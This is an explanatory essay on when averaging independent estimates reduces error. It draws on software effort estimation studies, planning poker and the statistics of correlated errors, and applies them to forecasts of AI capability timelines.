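# Combining independent estimates in AI forecasting: what research on software effort estimation predicts

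## What does it mean to combine independent estimates?

Early estimates of how many hours a software project will take tend to be too low. In *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Magne Jørgensen (2014) put the average overrun at around 30 percent and saw little sign that accuracy had improved since the 1980s. He also listed seven findings with good support in the research. One is that the average of estimates from several different sources is usually closer to the true figure than most of the individual estimates are.

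The finding depends on the estimates being independent. Jørgensen considers them independent if their sources "differ in expertise, background, and estimation process". A database specialist who counts the tables that need changing and a manager who looks up the cost of three similar projects would meet that condition fairly well, but two managers who look up the same three projects would not.

People who forecast AI progress also average their forecasts, often hoping for the same benefit. Whether they can expect it depends on how averaging affects errors and on what "independent" means.

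### Estimates, averages and errors

An effort estimate predicts how many work hours a software task or project will take, for example "the refund button for this web shop will take 40 hours". A milestone forecast predicts when AI will reach a stated capability, or how capable it will be by a stated date. A typical one appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It concerns an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

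Suppose five developers estimate the refund button at 30, 35, 40, 50 and 120 hours, and it takes 45. There are three common ways to turn their numbers into one:

- The mean is the sum divided by five, which gives 55 hours.
- The median is the middle number, 40.
- The trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest numbers (here one at each end) and averages the rest, which gives about 42.

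The estimate of 120 hours raises the mean, so the mean misses by 10 hours and is more accurate than only two of the five individual estimates. The median misses by 5 hours, the same as the best individual estimate. The trimmed mean misses by about 3 hours, less than any individual estimate. All three methods are mechanical combination, meaning that a fixed rule combines the estimates without any discussion.

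The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the estimates, because if the truth lies above the median, every estimate below the median is at least as far away. This guarantee is weak, because it holds even when all five developers are far off. "Better than most of the single estimates" is likewise only a comparison with the other estimates, so an average can meet that standard and still be inaccurate.

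An average can beat the individual estimates in it and still be bad. Suppose the refund button also needs 60 hours of changes to the accounting system, which the written description of the task did not mention. The work now takes 105 hours. Every estimate is 60 hours lower relative to the truth than before, so the mean, which was 10 hours too high, is now 50 hours too low. Those 60 hours are shared error, the part of the error that the sources have in common. Asking another five hundred developers to read the same description would not remove it. Averaging can cancel individual error, the part that belongs to only one source. For example, one developer might misremember an old project while another feels gloomy that morning, and if one estimate ends up too low and the other too high, the errors offset each other in the mean.

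Bias is a tendency to err in one direction across many questions. Estimators can share an error without being biased, since they can all be too high on one task and all too low on the next. The 30 percent overrun is a bias, and Jørgensen attributes much of it to bidding, because clients who pick the cheapest offer tend to pick the bidder who underestimated most. In-house projects show no such tendency. Another source of error is the anchor, a number such as the client's budget that estimators hear beforehand and shift their estimates toward without noticing. If the whole team has heard the same budget, their estimates all shift the same way, and Jørgensen knew of no reliable way to undo the effect afterwards.

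### Three things called independence

People call estimates independent for at least three reasons. The estimators may have worked separately, each settling on a number before seeing anyone else's. They may have used different evidence. Or their errors may be uncorrelated, so knowing that one source was too high on a task doesn't help you predict whether another was too.

Averaging gets its full benefit only when the errors are uncorrelated. Working separately and using different evidence can help, but neither guarantees this. Jørgensen's condition about expertise, background and process mostly concerns what the sources know and how they use it. In planning poker, which Jørgensen recommends, developers keep their work separate by each choosing a card with their estimate on it and showing the cards at the same moment. They then discuss the estimates, and Jørgensen thinks this adds something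 that mechanical combination lacks, since one developer may know of an activity that the others forgot. Jørgensen also recommends combining experts with formal estimation models because the two work so differently. The models are less accurate on average, but a less accurate source can still improve the combined estimate if it errs on different occasions.

Working separately does not help much in this example. Two developers, A and B, sit in different buildings and never speak. They estimate four tasks from the same written descriptions. Three of the descriptions omit some of the work. Minus signs mark estimates that are too low.

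| Task | Hours missing from the description | Error of A | Error of B | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | −25 | −15 | −20 |
| 3 | 40 | −35 | −45 | −40 |
| 4 | 60 | −65 | −55 | −60 |

The 5-hour slips are individual errors, and here they cancel exactly. The average is still short by the full number of missing hours. The two columns of errors would move together from task to task, as if A had copied from B.

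*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes causal dependence, where one person's opinion affects another's, from probabilistic dependence, where opinions are correlated. Opinions can be correlated without any contact between people if they have a common cause. The truth is one such cause, and a welcome one, because competent jurors tend to vote "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, so one vote is a clue to the next. The correlation that matters for a jury is the one that remains once the truth is held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunny weather that makes jurors see the good in a defendant. Even if we know the defendant is innocent, a first vote of "innocent" makes it more likely that the sun is shining, and therefore that the second juror will vote "innocent" too. This would happen even if the jurors had heard different witnesses, so different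 evidence doesn't guarantee independence either.

Shared evidence is the more common problem. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a majority of competent, independent jurors becomes practically certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, find that conclusion unrealistic because the jurors in arguably every courtroom, and the members of many expert panels, all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, as when someone has planted fingerprints, a thousand jurors are about as likely to be wrong as twelve.

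An experiment from software engineering shows how large the effect can be in practice, although it concerned programs and not estimates. N-version programming is a safety technique in which several people write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. It relies on the versions failing on different inputs. To test this, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification. The students were told not to discuss the work but could consult the same reference books. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and all the others were right more than 99% of the time.

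Yet on some of the test cases, eight versions failed at once. Even if every version had failed on 1% of cases, which is more than any of them did, independent failures would lead eight versions to fail on the same case only about once in 5,000 repetitions of the entire million-case experiment. Knight and Leveson had suspected that failures would coincide, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

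### Who makes forecasts of AI

Much AI forecasting now refers to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The research organization METR publishes the best-known figures. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks in its collection, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then works out how an AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates instead, so the measure already includes a few effort estimates.

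The forecasts come from five kinds of source. One is the expert survey, which puts the same questions to many researchers, economists and people in industry, and usually publishes the median. The largest regular survey is probably the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. When experts disagree that much, averaging their forecasts can reduce error, but the disagreement doesn't show that their errors are independent, since forecasts can scatter widely around a wrong answer.

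Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They usually know less about AI than the experts do and more about forecasting. Their median answer to the question about AI that outperforms professionals was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median.

Prediction platforms are websites where anyone can post a probability, or trade on one, and change it as news comes in. The site combines the entries into a running forecast. Users can often see this forecast before they add their own, so separate work is the kind of independence that platforms provide least.

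Explicit models of AI progress replace the overall hunch with equations or with trend extrapolation, which assumes the past rate of change will continue. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several such models to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much faster staff say they work with AI gave mid-2028, and extending the trend in the share of research tasks that the AI company Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. The three methods agree to within a year, which looks like strong confirmation if they are independent.

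Language models are the newest source of estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* presents results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares how well these models, superforecasters and the public forecast real events. A language model can produce a hundred forecasts as easily as one, but they are not necessarily a hundred independent opinions.

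### Why AI is a hard case

The finding about software estimates may not carry over to forecasts of AI capabilities and timelines, most plainly because the forecasters rely on the same data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project, Lifland's research group, originally built its model around METR's time horizons. By November 2026 the group had added other methods, but the biggest single reason for its newest and much earlier dates was again a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. If METR gets something wrong, the forecasters who rely on it will all get it wrong too. METR warns on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks described there, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model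 capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey illustrates what this does to a panel. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. These groups differ widely in expertise and background, as Jørgensen recommends. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. With more than seven months left in the year, the public's median was already too low, and the other two were less than half an hour above METR's figure.

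A few months earlier, a careful forecaster working alone from the same trend had missed in the same direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The past trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the number in case progress was speeding up. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative. The measurement was very rough (its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), so it might have overstated the model's ability. Still, averaging Cotra's forecast with others based on the same trend would have done little to correct for a change in that trend.

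Software estimates also concern many separate pieces of work. One task may run over because of a bad database, while the next finishes early because somebody finds a library that does half of it. But most milestone forecasts, whether about coding, research or office work, depend on how fast AI improves in general. A forecaster who misjudges that pace will tend to be wrong on all of these in the same direction. Language models may pick up the same misjudgment from training text that includes what the human forecasters wrote.

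Finally, it is hard to find out whose errors go together in AI forecasting, because an expert who predicts a milestone for 2050 may have to wait until then to see whether the prediction was right. A software team that estimates forty tasks a year can see after each one who guessed too high or too low, and can work out from those results whose errors go together.

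## How much did combining improve software effort estimates?

Researchers have checked combined estimates of software effort, and the single estimates that went into them, against the hours that finished projects took. They have done this for experts working with formal models, for groups of people, and for sets of algorithms. In most of these tests, the combined estimate was more accurate than the average source. It was seldom much more accurate than the best source, and a few tests found no gain.

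The two comparisons can make the same result look different. Suppose three sources miss by 10, 20 and 30 hours on average, and their combined estimate misses by 15. That is 25% better than the average source and 50% worse than the best one. A manager who knows which source is best should use it, but one who doesn't know and picks one at random can expect to miss by 20 hours, 5 more than with the combined estimate.

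Most of the studies report the mean absolute percentage error, which is the gap between the estimated and actual hours, divided by the actual hours and averaged over all projects. An estimate of 60 hours for a 40-hour task is off by 50%. High estimates can increase this measure more than low ones, because an estimate can't be more than 100% too low but can easily be 1,000% too high. This is why some of the averages below exceed 100%.

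### Experts and formal models

A formal model estimates the hours a project will take from a few facts about it, such as its size and complexity. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed sixteen studies that compared such models with expert judgment. The experts were more accurate on average in ten studies and the models in six. Since neither was consistently more accurate, combining them seems an obvious step, but only four of the sixteen studies tried it.

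Kusters, van Genuchten and Heemstra (1990) gave fourteen project leaders a description of one finished project. The leaders first estimated its effort themselves, then used two commercial estimation tools, and then settled on a final figure with all three numbers in front of them. The project had taken 8 person-months. The leaders' own estimates averaged 28.4, the two tools' estimates averaged 27.7 and 48.5, and the final figures averaged 27.7. Combining therefore reduced an error of about 20 person-months by less than one. All three sources were far too high on average, so their errors had little chance to cancel. The leaders seem to have given less weight to the worse tool, since a plain average of the three numbers would have been 34.9.

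The experiment by Myrtveit and Stensrud (1999) was larger. Each of 68 software professionals received one project at random from a set of 48, along with data on the other 47. They estimated the project's effort first on their own, then after seeing the output of an analogy model, which looks up similar past projects, and again after seeing the output of a regression model, which fits a formula to past data.

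| Source | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|
| Experts alone | 243% |
| Analogy model alone | 154% |
| Regression model alone | 127% |
| Experts who had seen the analogy model's output | 126% |
| Experts who had seen the regression model's output | 136% |

The experts' error fell by almost half when they saw a model's output. The combination was also more accurate than the analogy model alone, but slightly less accurate than the regression model alone. Jørgensen's 2007 review counts this experiment as an improvement over either source alone, but Jørgensen's earlier *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* reported that the models did as well as the combination or better. The professionals wrongly thought that the models had not helped them.

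But the experts had little chance to contribute anything of their own, because they saw only the kind of numerical data that the models used, with no written description of the work and no client to question. Jørgensen calculated that experts' average error was 157% in the studies that gave them only the models' inputs and 36% in those where they knew more. The projects in the two sets of studies may have differed in difficulty, but the gap is large. Much of the reason to combine experts' estimates with a model's is that experts know things the model doesn't, and an experiment like this withholds that information.

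Kitchenham, Pfleeger and colleagues (2002) studied 145 maintenance projects at one company. The mean error was 25% on projects estimated by expert judgment alone and 27% on projects where the company averaged the results of two or more estimation methods. Because these were different projects, the figures don't show how averaging would have done on the projects estimated by experts alone. Project managers chose the method case by case, and Jørgensen points out that they may have used expert judgment for the simplest projects.

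MacDonell and Shepperd (2003) ran the cleanest of the four tests, because all their sources estimated the same tasks and the combination was a simple average. One company's project managers had made their estimates during normal work. MacDonell and Shepperd built a regression model and a case-based reasoning model (another kind of analogy model) from 51 finished tasks and tested them on 26 others, then repeated this with a different split of the data. The table shows the sum of the errors over the 26 test tasks for each split.

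| Source | Error in the first test (hours) | Error in the second test (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Project managers | 296 | 410 |
| Case-based reasoning model | 254 | 360 |
| Regression model | 241 | 223 |
| Average of all three | 214 | 226 |

The average was 11% more accurate than the best single source in the first test and about 1% less accurate in the second, even though a third of it came from the project managers, who were by far the least accurate source. When one source was badly wrong about a task, one or both of the others tended to be much closer. MacDonell and Shepperd also looked for a rule that a company could use to decide in advance which method to trust for a given task, but they couldn't find one.

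Jørgensen concluded from the four studies that a combination is about as accurate as the best of the other methods. This is useful because the best method is hard to identify beforehand. Vicinanza, Mukhopadhyay and Prietula (1991) recruited five professionals with at least ten years of experience and a reputation among their peers for accurate estimates. On the same ten projects, the best of them had a mean error of 32% and the worst 1,107%. The worst came from military software, a different field from the test projects. Past accuracy is a somewhat better guide than reputation. In a study of twenty professionals that Jørgensen describes, the correlation between accuracy on earlier and later tasks was 0.40, and using earlier errors to pick the more over-optimistic of two people would have been right 68% of the time.

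### Twenty professionals and one project

For the earlier of the two reviews, Jørgensen found only two software studies that tested combining several people's estimates. One averaged the estimates and the other used group discussion, and both reported better accuracy.

*Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004) describes an experiment that lets us compare averaging and discussion directly. The participants were twenty employees of a Norwegian web-development company, five from each of four roles: sales and client managers, project managers, user analysts and programmers. They read the specification of a publishing system for a technical magazine, which the company was building at the time. Each person spent 45 to 60 minutes on an individual estimate. They then formed five groups, each with one person from every role, and had about an hour to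 agree on an estimate. Afterwards, all twenty gave a personal estimate again.

| Group | Individual estimates (hours) | Their mean | Estimate the group agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960, 960, 1,200, 1,500 | 1,155 | 1,100 |
| B | 585, 1,140, 1,550, 1,820 | 1,274 | 1,500 |
| C | 220, 300, 1,260, 1,850 | 908 | 1,550 |
| D | 547, 620, 660, 914 | 685 | 1,339 |
| E | 900, 984, 1,500, 2,286 | 1,418 | 2,251 |

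The project took 2,365 hours, more than any of the twenty people had estimated. There was therefore no bracketing, meaning that no two estimates lay on opposite sides of the true value. The mean of the twenty estimates was 1,088 hours, which is 1,277 hours too low. The individual estimates were also off by 1,277 hours on average, so averaging them removed none of the error. The mean was still closer to the true value than most of the estimates (eleven of the twenty).

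Discussion did much better. The five groups' agreed estimates averaged 1,548 hours, which was still far too low but cut the error by 36%. Four groups ended up closer to the truth than the mean of their members' estimates, while group A ended up slightly further away. Before the discussion, group D's members agreed with each other more closely than the members of any other group, and they were also the furthest from the truth. They then settled on 1,339 hours, although none of them had estimated more than 914. A mean, median or trimmed mean could not have produced that figure, because it always lies between the lowest and highest estimates.

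This is probably because people had left out parts of the work. Five participants wrote that forgotten activities were the main reason their own estimates had been lower than the group's. Some groups also found activities that none of their members had listed.

The experiment's most serious weakness is that it used a single project. When everyone starts out too low, anything that raises the estimates will look like an improvement, whether it is new knowledge or just greater caution. The experiment also had no comparison group of people who estimated a second time on their own. An extra hour of thought might have turned up some of the missing activities without any discussion. Moløkken-Østvold adds that the company might have needed more or fewer hours if it had built the same system again.

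### Planning poker and Delphi

Many software teams now discuss their estimates in a more orderly way, by playing planning poker. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Prediction Methods and Principles*, describe the usual steps:

1. Each person privately chooses a card, and everyone shows their card at the same moment.
2. The people with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons.
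3. The team discusses the differences and anything new that has come up.
4. The team repeats these steps until it agrees or has played a set number of rounds, for example three. If it still disagrees, it takes the median, the trimmed mean or the mean.

Planning poker borrows from an older method called Delphi, in which experts send anonymous estimates to a moderator over several rounds and never meet. Wideband Delphi, which the software engineer Barry Boehm developed with colleagues, adds group meetings before and between the rounds. Planning poker isn't anonymous, but it allows open conversation and needs much less administration, according to a comparison by Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold in *Know when to hold ‘em, know when to fold ‘em*. Delphi seems to be rare in software companies. Moløkken-Østvold mentions an outsourcing company that used it for 3 of 145 projects, while a project manager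 alone estimated 104 of them.

Some field results for planning poker are encouraging. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that it lowered the median error from 50% to 33% in one software company. *A case study research on software cost estimation* found that wideband Delphi and planning poker both made estimates more accurate in two companies that had relied on ordinary expert estimates, with planning poker slightly ahead.

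In *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*, Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen (2007) introduced planning poker for half of the tasks in a real project. The estimates the team agreed on were less optimistic and more accurate than a mechanical combination of the individual estimates for the same tasks. The other half of the tasks served as a control. A single expert estimated each of them, about as accurately as the team did with planning poker.

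These two findings involve different comparisons, so they need not conflict. For the planning poker tasks, the benchmark was a mixture of everyone's first guesses. For the control tasks, it was one person's estimate. That person may have known the task better than most of the team, since the slides by Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold on their Norwegian study indicate that the individual estimates were made when the tasks were written. Planning poker may therefore help a team most on tasks that nobody knows particularly well. The project, with four to six developers and four two-week work periods, was too small to settle this.

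The developers may also have done the work differently after discussing it. Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold examined the code and found that developers had removed about twice as many control statements and references to other parts of the program in the planning poker tasks as in the other tasks. This suggests that they spent extra time simplifying the code, which could be why some of those tasks overran.

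Developers can also fit the work to the estimate. A British team of eight to twelve developers used unstructured discussion for two releases and planning poker for the next two. Under both methods, the median task took exactly as long as estimated. Software estimates are rarely that accurate when nobody knows them in advance. Developers with a two-day estimate may polish the result until the two days are over, or cut corners to finish in time. Field studies like this one therefore partly measure how well teams keep to a plan.

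The clearest warning that discussion can make estimates worse comes from a study of students. In *On using planning poker for estimating user stories*, Mahnič and Hovelja (2012) had 13 student teams develop a web-based student records system. All teams received the same user stories, which are short descriptions of what users want the software to do. For each team they analyzed, Mahnič and Hovelja compared the average of the first-round estimates with the estimates the team later agreed on. The averages were already too low, and discussion lowered the estimates further. When a group of experts estimated the same stories, discussion brought their estimates much closer to the actual effort, and the agreed estimates tended to be more accurate than the average of the first round.

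Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a series of experiments in which groups of undergraduates were also more over-optimistic than individuals, perhaps because the groups talked more about what would help them finish than about what could go wrong.

### Why discussion can help or hurt

The earlier example of the refund button also shows how a discussion can spread one person's knowledge to the whole group, which averaging can't do. The five estimates were 30, 35, 40, 50 and 120 hours, and with the accounting changes the work took 105. Suppose the developer who said 50 knows about the accounting system and adds 60 hours for it. The mean rises from 55 to 67 hours, still 38 hours too low. The median stays at 40, because it doesn't depend on how far the upper estimates lie above it. If the developer mentions the accounting system in a meeting and all five add 60 hours, the mean becomes 115 and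 the median 100, which removes nearly all of the shared error.

A mistake can spread in the same way. Suppose the button needs no accounting changes and takes 45 hours, but someone in the meeting claims that a free library will do half the work. If everyone believes it and halves their estimate, the median drops from 40 to 20 hours. If the library turns out to be useless, the team's estimate is 25 hours too low instead of 5. If that developer had kept quiet and halved only their own estimate, the median would have moved by 5 hours at most.

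Discussion therefore works best when someone in the group knows something the others don't. The web company's groups each had a salesperson, a project manager, an analyst and a programmer, and Moløkken-Østvold suspects that groups with more similar backgrounds would have corrected their optimism less. The students had probably all taken the same courses and had seldom watched a project go wrong, so they had little to remind each other of and could easily share their confidence. Psychologists have long observed that groups leaning toward a risky choice often lean further after discussing it, and the student teams fit that pattern.

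Whichever way the discussion goes, it leaves the estimates less independent. In group B, personal opinions ranged from 585 to 1,820 hours before the meeting and from 1,400 to 1,500 after it. Averaging the four later estimates would achieve little, since all four people now held nearly the same opinion. One programmer in group C, however, still estimated 220 hours after the discussion. The five groups had not talked to each other, so their estimates remained far apart, from 1,100 to 2,251 hours. But all five were too low, so averaging them could not reduce their error either. Planning poker keeps estimates independent only in the first round, because everybody has heard the same arguments by the second.

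### Ensembles of algorithms

Researchers can test an algorithm on far more projects than a person could estimate before tiring. The algorithm learns from records of finished projects, each listing a few facts about the project and the hours it took. It then estimates the hours for another finished project, whose actual hours the researchers have held back. An ensemble is a set of such algorithms whose estimates are combined by a fixed rule.

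Kocaguneli, Menzies and Keung (2012) carried out the best-known test in *On the Value of Ensemble Effort Estimation*. They paired nine learning algorithms with ten ways of preparing the data, which gave them 90 single methods. They tried them on 20 data sets and scored them with seven error measures, because a method that looks best on one measure may look poor on another. Thirteen methods did well fairly consistently. The researchers then combined the top two, four, eight and thirteen, using three rules for each group, including the mean and the median. Ten of the twelve resulting ensembles outperformed all 90 single methods.

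This is the strongest result for combining in the software literature, because the ensembles beat the best single method as well as the average one. The best ensemble's ranking also stayed much the same across data sets and error measures, whereas the rankings of single methods tend to change. But Kocaguneli and colleagues chose the thirteen methods by their results on the same data sets that they then used to test the ensembles. The best single methods were also identified from those results, so the comparison is not obviously unfair, but a company with new projects may see a smaller benefit. Several of the 20 data sets were also parts of larger ones in the collection, so the 20 results are not independent.

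Kocaguneli, Kultur and Bener (2009) had also combined several algorithms earlier and found no significant improvement. The later study, unlike this one, dropped the weak methods before combining the rest, which may explain why it succeeded. That explanation would fit Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's advice for human estimators, which is to give more weight to people who are clearly and consistently better, and to use the median or trimmed mean when nobody knows who they are.

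*A Principled Evaluation of Ensembles of Learning Machines for Software Effort Estimation* (Minku and Yao, 2011) tested whether companies could use a ready-made ensemble method from machine learning. It compared three such methods with three single algorithms on 13 data sets. No method was consistently the best, but a single regression tree and an ensemble of neural networks were most often near the top. A regression tree is a very simple method that sorts projects into groups with questions such as whether a project exceeds a certain size, then uses each group's average hours as the estimate. The two usually performed about equally well, but the ensemble needed far more computation.

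This may be partly because the ensemble used bagging, which trains many copies of one algorithm on random samples from the same data and averages their estimates. The copies share a method and most of their evidence, much like managers who all look up the same past projects. Kocaguneli and colleagues combined different algorithms, but trained them all on the same records.

### How large and how reliable are the gains?

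*Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed 30 comparisons from other areas of forecasting. In all 30, equally weighted averages had less error than the typical single forecast. The reduction averaged 12.5% and ranged from 3% to 24%. The software results can be compared with these by calculating how much lower each combination's error was than the average error of its sources.

| Combined estimate | Error compared with the average source | Error compared with the best source |
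|---|---|---|
| Kusters and colleagues: project leaders' final figure | 27% lower | the same |
| Myrtveit and Stensrud: experts with the analogy model | 37% lower | 18% lower |
| Myrtveit and Stensrud: experts with the regression model | 26% lower | 7% higher |
| MacDonell and Shepperd: simple average, first test | 19% lower | 11% lower |
| MacDonell and Shepperd: simple average, second test | 32% lower | 1% higher |
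| Moløkken-Østvold: mean of twenty individual estimates | the same | 16 times as high |

Poor sources probably explain much of why combining seems to work better for software than for most other things. One very poor source raises the average error, which makes almost any sensible combination look good by comparison. In the experiment by Kusters and colleagues, the final figure was 27% better than the average source mainly because one tool was so bad, and it was still more than three times the true value. In the first three rows of the table, people had seen a model's output and could move toward it as far as they liked, which is different from taking an average. Only the last three rows show simple averages, and their gains are 19%, 32% and zero. Armstrong's 12.5% is probably a safer guide to what a company should expect from averaging.

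The samples are also smaller than they look. There were fourteen project leaders and twenty web professionals, but each group estimated only one project. More people would have made the average of their estimates more precise, but would not have removed any error they shared on that project. Researchers need many projects to learn how often averaging helps, and only a few of the tests with human estimators had more than a handful.

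Unpublished failures could also change the conclusions. Jørgensen says their effect is unknown, and notes that in eight of the sixteen studies the same people had built and evaluated the models. The research community is also small. Jørgensen wrote both reviews, co-wrote the book with Halkjelsvik, and supervised Moløkken-Østvold, with whom he ran the experiment at the web company. This is no reason to distrust the work, much of which reports results unfavorable to combining, but several publications that agree with each other here often rest on the same few experiments.

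The claim that an average beats most of its sources holds up well, partly because it is a modest claim. The evidence that averaging removes a useful amount of error is weaker, and the amount depends heavily on where the sources go wrong. MacDonell and Shepperd's managers and models made their worst mistakes on different tasks, and averaging their estimates removed a good deal of error. Averaging did not reduce the error at the web company, where all twenty professionals had underestimated the same project.

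## Why does averaging reduce error, and what limits the gain?

A short formula explains why averaging helped with MacDonell and Shepperd's estimates but not with those of the twenty web professionals. It splits the error into a part that shrinks as sources are added and a part that does not.

### The error of an average

Suppose n sources, all about equally good, estimate many tasks. Three numbers describe their errors:

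- b is the bias, meaning the average error over all the tasks.
- s² is the variance, meaning the average squared distance between a source's error and b. Its square root, s, is the typical size of the errors apart from the bias.
- r is the error correlation between any two of the sources.

On a single task, a source's error is b plus a chance error e, which averages zero over many tasks. "Chance" only means that it changes from task to task. An unusually vague description can cause such an error, and so can a bad mood. The expected squared error of the mean then follows in four steps:

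1. The error of the mean is the mean of the errors, which is b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n. Every source contributes the same b, so averaging leaves it as it was.
2. Squaring this gives b², the square of the averaged chance errors, and a cross term. The cross term is zero on average because the chance errors are. The expected squared error is therefore b² plus the variance of the averaged chance errors.
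3. The variance of a sum includes the variance of each item and the covariance of each item with every other. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², which add up to ns² + n(n − 1)rs².
4. Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n². This leaves s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The result is:

expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Averaging more sources reduces only the individual error, (1 − r)s²/n. The shared error, b² + rs², doesn't depend on n. The b² term comes from a bias that is the same on every task, and the rs² term comes from chance error that changes from task to task but affects all the sources together.

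As an example, the table shows the expected squared error of the mean estimate when sources are off by half a day on average (b = 0.5) and their chance errors are typically one day (s = 1).

| Number of sources | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

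Averaging ten independent sources cuts the squared error from 1.25 to 0.35. If the sources' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten cuts it only to 0.89, and adding more never brings it below 0.85. Two independent sources, at 0.75, are therefore more accurate than any number of correlated ones. The typical error, which is the square root of these figures, is 1.12 days for one source, 0.59 days for ten independent sources and 0.94 days for ten correlated ones.

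A negative correlation would be better still, because one source would tend to be too high when another was too low. But Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* notes that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so.

There is also direct evidence that averaging does not reduce bias. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues analyzed thousands of people's probability forecasts from a four-year geopolitical tournament, using a statistical model to split each improvement in accuracy into less bias, less noise and better use of information. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For people without training, the reduction in noise improved the score by about 0.07, while more bias and poorer use of information worsened it by 0.02. The extra bias arises because averages of probabilities tend to be too close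 to 50%. Enlarging the crowd from 5 people to 75 reduced noise a little more but did not reduce bias.

### How many independent sources are ten sources worth?

The effective number of sources puts the cost of correlation into a single figure. If m independent sources are averaged together, the variance of their mean is s²/m. Setting this equal to s²[r + (1 − r)/n] and solving for m gives:

effective number of sources = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

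Ten sources with a correlation of r = 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent sources. As the number of sources grows, this equivalent number approaches 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. Even with a correlation of 0.2, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most five independent sources.

The result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which described the upper limits as "remarkably low". It asked how many independent experts would leave the same uncertainty as a group of dependent ones, if a decision maker made the best possible use of the estimates. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) gives the answer for equally correlated experts, which is the formula above. Averaging matches the best possible use of the estimates when all the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated,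 because they should then get equal weight. The formula covers only chance errors, so any bias is additional.

The benefit of each additional source shrinks quickly. With r = 0.6, a second source raises the effective number by 0.25, a third by 0.11 and a tenth by 0.01. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found it surprising how little another correlated expert usually adds. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, describes a similar practical result from his study of American economic output with John Guerard, which used an extension of the 1985 model. For the current quarter, one econometric forecast was worth adding to a naive extrapolation of the past, but a second was not.

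Broomell and Budescu cite an average correlation of 0.60 between the forecasts of thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who predicted its advertising pages, and correlations from about 0.76 to 0.97 in studies of medicine, economics and sports. These figures may differ from the correlation between experts' errors, which the formula uses, because forecasts can move together simply by following the truth, as competent jurors' votes do.

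Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, makes the same distinction and measures something closer to what the formula requires. In his data, 698 experts on 40 panels estimated quantities from their own fields whose true values were known or later became known. For each estimate, Cooke recorded where the true value fell in the expert's own probability distribution, for example at its 10th or 80th percentile. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts on the same panel. If we treat this as an error correlation, which is only approximately right, a typical panel of 17 experts was worth about 2.3 independent ones.

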